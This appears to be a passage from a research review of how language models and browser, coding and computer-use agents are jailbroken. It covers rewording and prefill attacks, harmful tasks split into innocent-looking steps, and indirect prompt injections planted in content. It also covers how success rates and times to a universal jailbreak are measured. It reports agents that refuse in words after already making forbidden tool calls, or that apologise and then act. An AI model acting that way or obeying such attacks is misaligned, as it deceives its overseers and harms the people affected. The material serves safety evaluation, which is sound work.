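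The study also did not test the rewritten requests in chat, so its comparison between chat and agents covers only direct requests. Rewriting might have raised the chat totals just as much.

The largest uncertainty is whether the successful jailbreaks would have caused real harm. GPT-4o, which judged the results, was told to count attempts whether or not they worked. If the agent completed no recorded action on an imitation website, GPT-4o judged the agent's written reasoning instead, so some of the successes may be plans that the agent never carried out. The imitation sites were also simpler than real ones, and a real company might have blocked a false registration or repeated login attempts. Kumar and colleagues checked GPT-4o's verdicts and found errors in both directions, but thought them too few to change the main result.

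*AgentHarm*, published at about the same time, scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes. It has 110 basic tasks that require several tools, and it judges them by human-written criteria. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), GPT-4o completed 48–55% of the harmful tasks without a jailbreak. Adding a standard jailbreak text cut its refusals from 49% to 14%. These tools were artificial too, but the result makes it less likely that the BrowserART agents were making empty attempts.

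### Why did the agents refuse less?

Long input alone does not explain why agents comply with more harmful requests. Kumar and colleagues tested whether such requests get lost in the text agents read by putting the code of a long Wikipedia page, about 25,000 tokens, in front of each chat request. The number of harmful answers rose from 5 to 8 for Gemini but fell slightly for the other seven models, for example from 12 to 8 for GPT-4o.

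In the final version of *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (2025), Kumar and colleagues also gave the chat models dummy tools, such as one for sending email. The models resisted harmful requests about as well as they had without the tools. The researchers suspect that agents refuse less because the models lack safety training in settings that combine long inputs with tools, but they did not test that combination outside the full agent. The Wikipedia page also had nothing to do with the request, whereas an agent's input usually includes the form or inbox it needs for the task.

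The wording of the tasks could also explain some of the gap. Turning a chat request into a browser task makes it more specific and asks for an action instead of text. This is itself a small rewording, though the study counts the result as a direct request.

The software's step-by-step loop probably contributed too, because these agents had to keep refusing, while a chatbot has to refuse only once. In some of the published logs, the model apologised several times in a row, but the software kept prompting it for the next action and it eventually gave one. If a model refused 90% of the time at each step and the steps were independent, it would act at least once in ten steps about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Real steps are not independent, however, and a single click rarely completes a harmful task.

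A further experiment suggests that an answer's first few words matter, as Qi and colleagues found in chat. Anthropic's API let users write the opening of the model's answer. When the researchers supplied a compliant opening, the Claude 3 Opus agent attempted 57 tasks instead of 11. Adding human rewrites raised the number to 90.

### Refusing in words while acting

BrowserART's models are now old, but two studies from 2026 found a similar gap between what models write and what they do with tools.

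Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in regulated fields such as finance and medicine. They looked for cases in which a model refused a request in its final message but had already made a forbidden tool call, such as opening confidential patient records. All six models did this at least some of the time. When the researchers added an instruction to check that each action was authorised before calling a tool, they still found 219 cases, roughly 5% of the harmful requests run with that instruction.

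Some of these cases may be less alarming than they sound. The researchers judged refusal by the last message, so a model that opened the records, realised they were confidential and declined to pass them on would count as one of them. But opening the records was itself forbidden, and with a tool that transfers money or deletes files, refusing afterwards would be too late.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, compared chat and tool use more systematically in five open-weight models. They wrote each harmful request in three forms: one for chat, one for a model with tools, and one for a model with tools but with added pressure or jailbreak-style framing. They then counted how many of the requests that a model had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call in the other two forms.

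| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after a chat refusal | The same, with added pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75.3% | 51.9% | 65.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.5% | 28.7% | 34.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0% | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 13.2% | 10.7% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% | 9.8% |

The added pressure made a clear difference only for Qwen and, to a lesser extent, Mistral. For the other three models, most of the observed failures did not depend on a deliberate jailbreak. A user who had been refused in chat could have just made the same request to a version of the model with tools.

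As with BrowserART, though, the requests changed along with the setting. The versions for models with tools mentioned specific tools, so Gupta and colleagues can't separate the effect of having tools from the effect of the new wording. Command R's low rate is also misleading. It used a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, but every such call was unsafe.

The researchers then looked at the refusal signal inside the five models. It was weaker with tools than in chat for four of them, and in all five a weaker signal made an unsafe call more likely. Restoring the signal to its chat level prevented 90% of unsafe calls in Gemma but only 13% to 34% in the other four. Even then, the models mostly stopped using the tool instead of using it safely. The weaker signal is therefore the smaller part of the explanation for most of these models.

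It is unclear whether more refusal training in chat would make models less likely to act on harmful requests. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes a small pilot in which researchers trained models on written refusals and then checked whether they still called a search tool for harmful requests. The training carried over to tool calls in three of the combinations of model and method, but not in every model.

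### Coding and computer-use agents

Coding agents write and run programs, and computer-use agents control a desktop through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. A person can give either kind of agent a harmful task one piece at a time, much as Scale AI's red team hid a request in a series of innocent questions.

*AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) builds a test around this idea. Each case splits a harmful aim into steps that look legitimate on their own, so the agent has to notice where they lead. The attacks succeeded 73.63% of the time against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding software, when it ran Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder model. The figure is therefore evidence about Alibaba's refusal training inside Anthropic's software and doesn't show how often a Claude model would refuse.

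Anthropic now tests the misuse of coding and computer-use agents separately from harmful requests in chat. The results suggest that developers can improve refusals in agents. Anthropic reports that in Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious hacking requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused more legitimate requests.

Progress has not been steady from one model to the next. On safety tests for coding and computer use, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. All of these are a developer's tests of its own models, and they do not measure how long a determined person would need to get past a refusal.

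### Typed attacks and hidden instructions

Public contests provide better evidence about determined people. Gray Swan AI, the security company behind CYGNET, ran one with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people tried about 1.8 million times to make agents break their rules. The contest had 22 models, 44 scenarios and $171,800 in prizes.

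Contestants could attack directly or indirectly. Suppose a library's agent has instructions never to show one borrower another's loans. In a direct attack, a borrower types a message to the agent, perhaps claiming to be a librarian. In an indirect attack, the borrower plants an instruction in something the agent will read later, such as a book review. The indirect attack is a prompt injection, so only the direct one resembles rewording a refused request.

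| Type of violation | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% | 17.1% |
| Adopting a forbidden goal | 7.0% | not tested | 7.0% |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% | 15.9% |
| All types together | 5.7% | 27.1% | 12.7% |

Indirect attacks succeeded almost five times as often as direct ones, so the 5.7% success rate for direct attacks is a better measure of what people can achieve by rewording than the overall rate of 12.7%. Direct attacks got prohibited actions slightly less often than prohibited content. BrowserART might lead us to expect the opposite, but both results here came from agents, and the two categories used different scenarios.

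Even the 5.7% doesn't measure refusal training alone. Many scenarios tested rules set by the agent's operator, like the library's, and without those rules the model would have had no reason to refuse. Contestants also often forged text that looked like the operator's instructions or the model's own reasoning, which goes well beyond rewording a request.

The percentages are shares of user sessions. The success rate per attempt was only about 3.4%, or roughly 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts. Contestants still broke every model repeatedly on all the target behaviours, so neither figure means that the agents were safe when many people attacked them. Zou and colleagues later replayed a selection of the successful attacks against 19 models, including some not in the contest. Most of the models broke within ten tries in nearly all the scenarios.

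### The contests since 2025

Fixed tests of this kind go out of date quickly. Wallace and colleagues reported in July 2026 that OpenAI's latest models did too well on the commonly used robustness tests for those tests to be informative. Gray Swan now repeats its contests with new scenarios and models, but has concentrated on indirect attacks. It held six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection.

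*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the first of these. The 464 contestants had to make an agent do something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, keep its final message from revealing it. Their success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks worked most often on agents using specialised tools (4.8%), followed by computer-use agents (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%).

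These rates are not comparable with the much higher 27.1% for indirect attacks in the earlier contest, because the later contest tested newer models, also required concealment, and counted every attempt. Contestants could try an attack several times before submitting it for judging. Successes made up 12.8% of submissions, compared with 3.2% of attempts. Even Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of its 37 scenarios.

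Gray Swan relaunched its contest site on 20 October 2026 with a larger challenge, again on indirect prompt injection. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the prizes totalled $300,000 and that the sponsors included Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection. The models on the public site have their safeguards switched on, so when an attack fails there, the cause may be a filter rather than a refusal by the model.

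Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive and a co-author of the BrowserART paper, told Kahn that people in the first contest, in September 2024, jailbroke the easiest chatbots within minutes. Chatbots from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever contestants could usually jailbreak them within about a day. The most successful contestant on the original site was a lawyer from Melbourne.

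Fredrikson said that attacking agents takes more technical skill because the attacker has to set up a web page or forum post for the agent to find. Fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. Gray Swan sells security testing and needs to recruit such people, so it has an interest in describing them as scarce. But Fredrikson thought that an undergraduate with no technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience.

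## How far can the reported success rates and times be trusted?

The times Fredrikson gave for breaking chatbots are one organiser's impressions of a contest. Published success rates are less exact than they look, because they depend on who judged the answers, how many tries each attacker had and how skilled the attackers were. Changing any of these can move the rate for the same model by tens of percentage points.

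### Who decides that an attack succeeded?

Suppose someone asks a model for a fake news story, and it writes one about a car that runs on pizza. A judge that searches for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" finds none and counts the attempt as a success. A human judge might decide the story couldn't fool anybody and count it as a failure.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers to see how researchers decide what counts as a successful attack. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the model used as a judge.

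They then tested how much the choice of judge matters. They attacked two small Llama models with GCG, the method that adds computed strings, using 520 harmful requests for each model. Eight automatic judges scored all 1,040 answers, and one of the researchers also labelled them by hand and found 48 successes. The table shows five of the eight judges.

| Judge | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Successes missed | Failures counted as successes |
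|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| Search for refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| HarmBench's judge | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, rating from 1 to 5, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, written criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

The two models were about equally vulnerable according to the researcher's labels. Llama 2 looked more vulnerable under HarmBench's judge, though that difference may be due to chance, while Llama 3 looked more vulnerable under OpenAI's moderation tool. HarmBench's judge missed 14 Llama 3 answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake reviews. The moderation tool is given only the answer, and it flagged many refusals because they mentioned bombs or weapons.

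The GPT-4o judge without criteria counted as many successes as the researcher, but the researcher had not judged a third of them to be successes. A matching total is therefore weak evidence that a judge is accurate. The success rate also depends on the cutoff. With the same ratings, it would have been 1.3% instead of 4.6% if only the top rating of 5 had counted as a success, rather than 3 or more.

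All of these errors are disagreements with one person, who followed a rule that others might not have chosen. For weapons and hacking, any steps towards the goal counted as a success, even if they wouldn't have worked, while fake news counted only if it could cause harm. Large differences between attacks are safer to rely on. All eight judges gave a second attack, which suppresses the refusal signal inside the model, a success rate at least 58 points higher than GCG's.

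Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, had described the problem two years earlier. They tried to reproduce a published attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic and reportedly succeeded 43% of the time against GPT-4. Most of the answers they got were vacuous or incoherent. They proposed scoring each answer as

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

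where "refused" is 1 or 0, and a judge model rates how specific and convincing the answer is, each on a scale that runs from 0 to 1 after conversion. Gibberish then scores no better than a refusal.

Five paid raters scored 1,361 answers as a check on the method. On a scale from 0 to 1, a search for refusal phrases gave scores that averaged 0.48 higher than the human ones, while StrongREJECT's averaged only 0.01 higher. The phrase search also tended to rank the less effective attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo higher. Its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, compared with 0.85 for StrongREJECT's.

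HarmBench's judge did nearly as well as StrongREJECT in that comparison, but it missed 21 of the 48 successes in Wan's. A judge that is accurate on one set of answers may not be accurate on another, so researchers need to check it on a sample of their own.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested the translation attack again, using 50 requests translated into four languages, including Scots Gaelic, on three small models. The attack succeeded 96.0% of the time when any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% of the time when a judge model applied StrongREJECT's criteria. The researchers read 50 of one model's answers and found that 31 just translated the request back into English.

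Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of a judge's mistakes. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the measured rate is

t·α + f·(1 − α)

A judge might correctly flag 90% of successful attacks (t = 0.90) and wrongly flag 2% of failed ones (f = 0.02). If an attack really succeeds half the time, the measured rate is 46%, which is close enough for most purposes. If it succeeds 1% of the time, the measured rate is 2.9%, almost three times the true rate. Judging errors therefore matter more as models get harder to break.

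Success rates can also be too high because some of the test requests aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests. Models had answered between 31% and 52% of them when asked directly. One request was for tips on using adult dating apps. Answering it isn't a safety failure, but the answer still counts toward the success rate.

### Is the answer any use?

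An answer can break a company's rules and still be wrong. Checking its accuracy directly is difficult because it takes expert knowledge to tell whether dangerous instructions would work. Researchers also usually have no version of the model without refusals to compare with.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around this by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse either school mathematics or multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, then tried eight kinds of jailbreak. They defined the jailbreak tax as

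(accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

"Before" refers to the model without the added refusals, and "after" counts only the questions that the jailbroken model answered.

The tax varied widely between attacks. Llama 3.1 70B originally answered 93.9% of the school mathematics questions correctly. PAIR, the automated attack that keeps rewriting a request, cut this by 91%, to about 8%. Filling the prompt with examples of a model complying reduced accuracy very little. An attack's success rate did not predict its tax, and the largest Llama model, with 405 billion parameters, did not have a lower tax than the smaller ones.

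In another test, the researchers relied on a model's own safety training. They rewrote math problems to mention subjects such as bombs, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to solve most of them. PAIR and a similar attack got answers more than 99% of the time, and the largest loss of accuracy was 26%. The researchers measured this loss against accuracy on the same kind of problem rewritten about unicorns and magic potions, so the odd subjects alone can't explain it.

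A year later, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached a much less reassuring result in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, applied 28 jailbreaks to harmless science questions, mostly in biology. Many of the jailbreaks came from experienced red teamers who had attacked the company's filters, and 19 used ciphers. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of prompting for an answer and kept the best result, as a serious attacker would. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy and Claude Opus 4.6, at maximum reasoning effort, lost 7.7%.

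The difference between the two studies probably comes from both the attacks and the models. PAIR has another model rewrite the prompt, which can change the question. A more capable target can't recover a number that the rewriting dropped, which may be why the larger Llama models did no better. The 28 jailbreaks in the 2026 study were fixed templates that kept the whole question, though sometimes encoded. For the encoded questions, a model's accuracy closely followed its success at decoding (a correlation of 0.79), and Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't.

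The results for jailbreaks without ciphers are the most relevant to ordinary rewording. Jailbreaks based on role play or inserted instructions made Haiku 4.5 considerably less accurate, but the loss was under 10% for Sonnet 4 and the stronger models. It therefore seems unsafe to assume that a strong model will give a much worse answer to a reworded request. More demanding tasks may be an exception. The average loss was 21.8% on the test that needed the most reasoning, compared with 12.0% on the one that needed the least, and the loss was 40% in a preliminary test on an agent task.

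Both studies measure how well a model answers a fixed question. They don't measure what an attacker loses by having to ask for less, as happened with some of the past-tense requests. Someone who softens a request to get past a refusal may get an accurate answer to a less useful question.

### What repeated attempts do to a success rate

Most tests allow several tries at each request. If one try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

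1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. For the same model, a study that allows one attempt per request could therefore report a 10% success rate, while a study that allows 20 could report about 88%.

Researchers have compared success rates for attacks that were given very different numbers of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a 2023 paper that reported an 89% success rate for its own attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for GCG. The new attack had 392 answers to choose from for each request, while GCG had one. An attack that works on 1% of tries has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries, so the two figures can't show which attack is better.

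The number of tries can reverse the ranking of two attacks. In one of Nguyen's tests, an attack that rewrites the request succeeded 64% of the time, twice as often as one that uses a fixed fictional setting. But the rewriting attack had up to 25 answers per request, and the fictional one had only one. When the researchers allowed each at most five, the rewriting attack fell to 16% and the fictional one rose to 66%. They also reduced the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

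Repetition alone can raise the success rate. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without rewording them. None succeeded with one answer per request, but with 100 answers per request, half got at least one harmful answer according to the StrongREJECT-style judge, and about 42% did according to an informal reading by one of the researchers. If a study gives a reworded request 20 tries and the direct request only one, some of the apparent effect of rewording comes from the extra tries.

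Extra tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly counts 1% of failures as successes would report at least one false success in 50 independent failures about 40% of the time.

### Why real attempts don't follow the formula

Requests differ in difficulty, so the same average success rate can result from very different success rates on individual requests. In each row below, a single try succeeds 10% of the time on average across requests, and repeated tries at the same request are independent.

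| Chance of success on each try | Requests broken within 20 tries |
|---|---|
| 10% for every request | 88% |
| Varies widely, mostly low | 69% |
| 20% for half the requests, 0% for the rest | 49% |
| 100% for a tenth of the requests, 0% for the rest | 10% |

For a given average success rate per try, variation between requests always lowers the share of requests that succeed after repeated tries. Extra tries add nothing for requests that would have succeeded anyway, and they do little for those that almost never succeed.

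The second row uses a beta distribution, a standard way to describe probabilities that vary between 0 and 1. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models jailbreaks with this distribution. Its average is α/(α + β), where α and β are the distribution's two parameters. With α = 1 and β = 9, the average is 10%, and the share of requests broken within N tries is N/(9 + N), or 20/29 for N = 20.

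Real results can be more extreme. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports that some requests succeeded on nearly every try, while a large share never succeeded in 100 tries. A beta distribution alone couldn't describe this, so the paper's model adds a group of requests that never succeed. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains a related pattern in earlier jailbreak data. Over many tries, the average success rate approaches 100% much more slowly than the simple formula predicts, because some requests have a very small chance of success on each try.

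Under the beta distribution above, an attacker's first try has a 10% chance of success. After 20 failures, the next try has a 1/30 chance, or about 3%, because the requests that are still refused are mostly the hard ones.

These calculations assume that every try has the same, independent chance of success, which is reasonable for a program that repeats the same prompt. A person, however, reads each refusal and changes the prompt. Suppose the chance of success starts at 2% and rises by two percentage points with each try, as the attacker learns what triggers a refusal. The attacker would then succeed within ten tries about 69% of the time, compared with 18% at a constant 2% chance.

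A person can also do worse than the formula predicts. Someone who tells ten versions of the same unconvincing story has tried little more than one idea. Earlier refusals also stay in the conversation and can make the next one more likely. For example, Scale AI's red teamers often had to start again after RR collapsed into gibberish. On a commercial service, the company may flag or close an account because of a run of refused requests.

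### Who was attacking?

*Don't Listen To Me* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the best evidence on people without special skills. The researchers recruited 92 people who had used ChatGPT and asked them to rate their knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10. They classed the half who rated themselves 5 or lower as novices and the other half as experts. All of them were asked to get a believable fake news story out of GPT-3.5. They could try as often as they liked and stop whenever they wanted.

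Of the 46 novices, 39 started with the direct request, compared with 11 of the 46 experts. The direct request never worked. After that, 21 of the novices made only a small change, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, which also failed. But many later found something that worked. Some presented the request as a way of protecting people, and everyone who tried this got at least one detailed answer.

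The experts were more successful overall, and some novices got only refusals, but skill may not explain the whole difference. Yu and colleagues scored people by their best answer and by the sum of their scores, and both measures favour people who keep going for longer. Neither measure accounts for time, so the study can't show how quickly a novice succeeds.

Much of the experts' skill was knowing what had worked for other people. Forty-one of the experts imitated public jailbreaks, often down to particular keywords. The novices' ideas were more varied, perhaps because they had seen fewer examples. Half of the participants could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts. Having access to it made no statistically significant difference to their best scores, though with 46 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect.

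This was one fairly mild request to a very old model, so we can't apply the result to a request about weapons or to a current model. Later tests have tended to recruit more experienced people. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic invited 405 people to attack its filters, and most had jailbroken models before. They described their own experience by choosing between newcomer, hobbyist and full-time bug hunter.

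*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) provides newer evidence on how much expertise can add, although not from ordinary users. Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques and 500 chosen by experts. They called a combination universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five dangerous subject areas, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

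| Model | Random combinations that were universal | Expert-chosen combinations that were universal |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 6.3% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.8% | 46.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% |

On the two weaker models, a combination chosen by an expert was 12 to 26 times as likely to be universal as one from the random search. Yet both methods ranked the models in the same order and did best in the same subject areas. The attackers' skill therefore seems to affect the size of a success rate more than which model looks weaker. But these were fixed prompts, and an expert who can respond to a model's answers might find weaknesses that neither method revealed.

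### When does the clock start?

Reported times have these problems too, and they can also leave out other people's work. If an attacker adapts a public jailbreak in ten minutes, that figure excludes the hours somebody else spent inventing it. Timm and colleagues took most of their techniques from papers, code repositories and online forums, then adapted them because companies tend to block the exact prompts that circulate. Ten minutes may be the right figure for judging the risk from someone who reads those forums, but it is far too low as an estimate of how long it takes to find a new jailbreak.

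Many of the reported times are also estimates from memory, including those from the hobbyists whom Inie and colleagues interviewed. People probably remember their successful sessions better than their failed ones. Even properly recorded times make an attack look too quick if the average leaves out failed attempts.

Testers often have advantages that a member of the public lacks. They may attack the model without its filters, and they don't usually risk losing their accounts. Some also get inside information about the defence, as Nasr's attacking model did. Their results are therefore a poor estimate of how long an outsider would need.

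### What a study needs to report

Chouldechova and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues and Wan and colleagues all recommend ways to make success rates easier to compare. With the details that matter for human attackers and working times added, a study should report at least:

- **Requests:** what they were, and how often the direct request succeeded with the same number of tries.
- **Success:** the definition, the judge's instructions and cutoff, how often the judge agreed with people on each model and attack, and whether anyone checked that the answers were correct.
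- **Tries:** the limit on attempts or time, the rule for stopping, and whether the rate counts prompts or requests.
- **Time:** whether someone recorded or estimated it, and whether it includes failures and preparation.
- **Attackers:** how many there were, their experience and pay, and which public jailbreaks or software they could use.
- **System:** the exact model and settings, which filters were on, whether accounts could be banned, and any special access.

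## How long does it take against the systems of 2025 and 2026?

Successful attacks in Scale AI's 2024 study took about 15 minutes on average, and each got one harmful answer from a small model with no filters. The UK AI Security Institute has since published times for leading commercial systems, some as long as seven hours. The institute times a different task, though. Its testers attack the whole product, including its filters, and finish only when they have a universal jailbreak, so the longer times don't mean that models have become 30 times harder to break.

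Xander Davies, in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, calls a universal jailbreak "a recipe you can use to consistently get out harmful, accurate information". His team at the institute does the testing and tries to imitate someone with a long project rather than a single question. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card gives a similar reason for concentrating on universal jailbreaks. Serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and needing a new jailbreak for each one would soon become impractical for an attacker.

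A universal jailbreak can be worse for the defender than a jailbreak that works for only one exchange, even if it takes longer to find, because the attacker can reuse it. The two times therefore aren't directly comparable. At 15 minutes per jailbreak, 100 separate exchanges would take 25 hours. A universal jailbreak that takes seven hours to find works out at about four minutes per exchange over the same 100 exchanges, and less if the attacker keeps using it.

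### Ten minutes, then seven hours

The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers two years of testing. The testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they tried. The institute also compared two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025, using requests about biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. An expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the first system and more than seven hours to jailbreak the second, about 40 times as long.

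The first expert used an already public attack, so the ten minutes exclude the time someone else spent inventing it. On the second system, the testers had to develop a new attack. The 40-fold difference is therefore partly due to inventing an attack rather than copying one. This still matters in practice, because far more people can copy a jailbreak than invent one.

The institute doesn't name the two systems. If they come from different companies, some of the difference could have existed between those companies all along. The institute also expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. It warns that a model's compliance in these two tests doesn't show that the answers were accurate or that a novice could have used them.

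Even so, the second result is an improvement. The institute attributes it to extra layers of protection, including better safety training and real-time monitoring, and to the companies' growing effort to find and quickly fix universal jailbreaks.

### The same system can take ten minutes or five hours

The seven-hour figure describes the best-defended subject on a well-defended system. Davies gives two other comparisons, which show how much depends on the choice of subject and company:

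| What differs | Harder case | Easier case |
|---|---|---|
| Subject, on one system | About 5 hours (biological misuse) | About 10 minutes (other harmful requests) |
| Company, among recent systems | About 5 hours | About 30 minutes |

Companies have put much of their effort into a few subjects. Some of their monitoring models, for example, cover only biological misuse, not fraud. The institute adds that subjects with few innocent uses may be easier to defend, because a company can block more without hindering legitimate users. Coverage can be patchy even within one subject, and the testers got answers to some harmful requests without any jailbreak.

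This helps explain why public claims about jailbreaks often conflict. A company may report that its new model is very robust, and within a day people post harmful answers from it. Davies points out that both can be right, because the company may have tested the few subjects it defends best and the people posting may have asked about others.

Open-weight models are the easiest targets, because attackers can remove the refusals and run the model without filters. The developer also can't repair a copy that somebody has already downloaded. The organisers' summary of Davies's talk describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, but that figure isn't in the transcript.

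### How rough is time as a measure?

Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric" and says the team is working on better ones. One problem is that each published time comes from a single search, and how long a search takes depends partly on luck.

To see how much luck could matter, suppose a search is equally likely to succeed in any given minute, however long it has already lasted. For two equally hard systems, the chance that one search takes at least r times as long as the other is then

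2 / (1 + r)

The chance is about 18% for the tenfold difference between companies, 6% for the 30-fold difference between subjects, and 5% for the 40-fold difference between the two systems in the *Trends Report*. The formula fits the last case badly, because applying a known attack is not much like a random search. Luck could easily produce the difference between companies, but it is a less likely explanation for the other two. The institute has tested other systems, so it may have better grounds for its conclusions than these pairs.

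The testers also change. Davies says the team has come up with more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders have made progress. A system that takes the more experienced team seven hours to break is probably better defended than one that took the same team seven hours two years earlier. If so, the times understate how much defences have improved against an attacker of fixed skill.

A third problem is that the time a jailbreak takes depends on what the testers already know about the target. Somebody who has attacked a company's last three models will have a good idea where to start on the fourth.

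### Does a more capable model take longer to break?

Davies recalls that people once expected smarter models to understand the situation well enough to refuse. Davies sees a slight tendency for more capable models to resist better, but nothing close to a 40-fold change. The institute's evidence for a weak link between capability and robustness, the R² of 0.097 (a correlation of about 0.3), comes from the 2025 contest on attacking agents and concerns attack success rates, not hours.

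Greater model capability can even help the attacker. The institute's example is an attacker who talks to the model in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model can't read.

### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

For 2026, the published times come from OpenAI's accounts of tests that the institute ran before two releases. Both tests were about cyberattacks.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak. It drew forbidden answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model worked as an agent. In the institute's own account, as summarised in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak worked just as widely.

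OpenAI then changed its safeguards several times. The institute couldn't check whether the final version stopped the attack, because the copy it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI reports that the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that other outside red teams had found and verified. That is reassuring about those attacks, but new ones could still work against it.

The institute tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds in the summer of 2026, reporting the jailbreaks it found so that OpenAI could strengthen the system before the next round. In every round up to the launch in July, the testers found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests, often within hours. These worked on long tasks such as finding software flaws and writing programs to exploit them, and they did not seem to reduce the model's skill. OpenAI worked to block each one before launch, but says the institute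 expects more testing to find similar jailbreaks.

The testers had much more information than a real attacker, who would see only that an attempt had failed. They could read OpenAI's exact policy and the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and they saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each message.

A combination lock shows how much this kind of feedback can matter. A four-digit lock has 10,000 combinations, and somebody who learns only whether it opened may have to try them all. If the lock also showed which digits were right, 40 tries would be enough, ten for each digit. The analogy to jailbreaks is rough, and OpenAI has published no comparison of testers with and without this access. But "within hours" is probably a good deal faster than an equally skilled outsider could manage.

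| Target | Subject | Expert time | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed system, 2024–25 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes | Attack already public |
| Unnamed system, six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours | New attack |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Cyberattacks | 6 hours | New attack |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Cyberattacks | Often within hours | Inside information, several rounds |

The table shows that the institute's experts could still break leading systems within a working day or so. It doesn't show that defences stopped improving after 2025, because the subject changed from biology to cyberattacks, and Davies's example shows that a change of subject can alter the time 30-fold on one system. The last two rows are also hard to compare because the access changed between them.

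Four private red-teaming organisations also tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month, starting on 3 June, with inside access similar to the institute's. Many of their testers had attacked earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI also used over 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time, or about 80 years on one processor, to search for universal jailbreaks automatically. OpenAI says that before launch it dealt with everything the private teams found, but it doesn't report how long a typical find took them.

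### Scores for GPT-6 Astra, but no hours

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra eight weeks after GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol and mentions internal and external testing. It gives no working times, so the table leaves out Astra.

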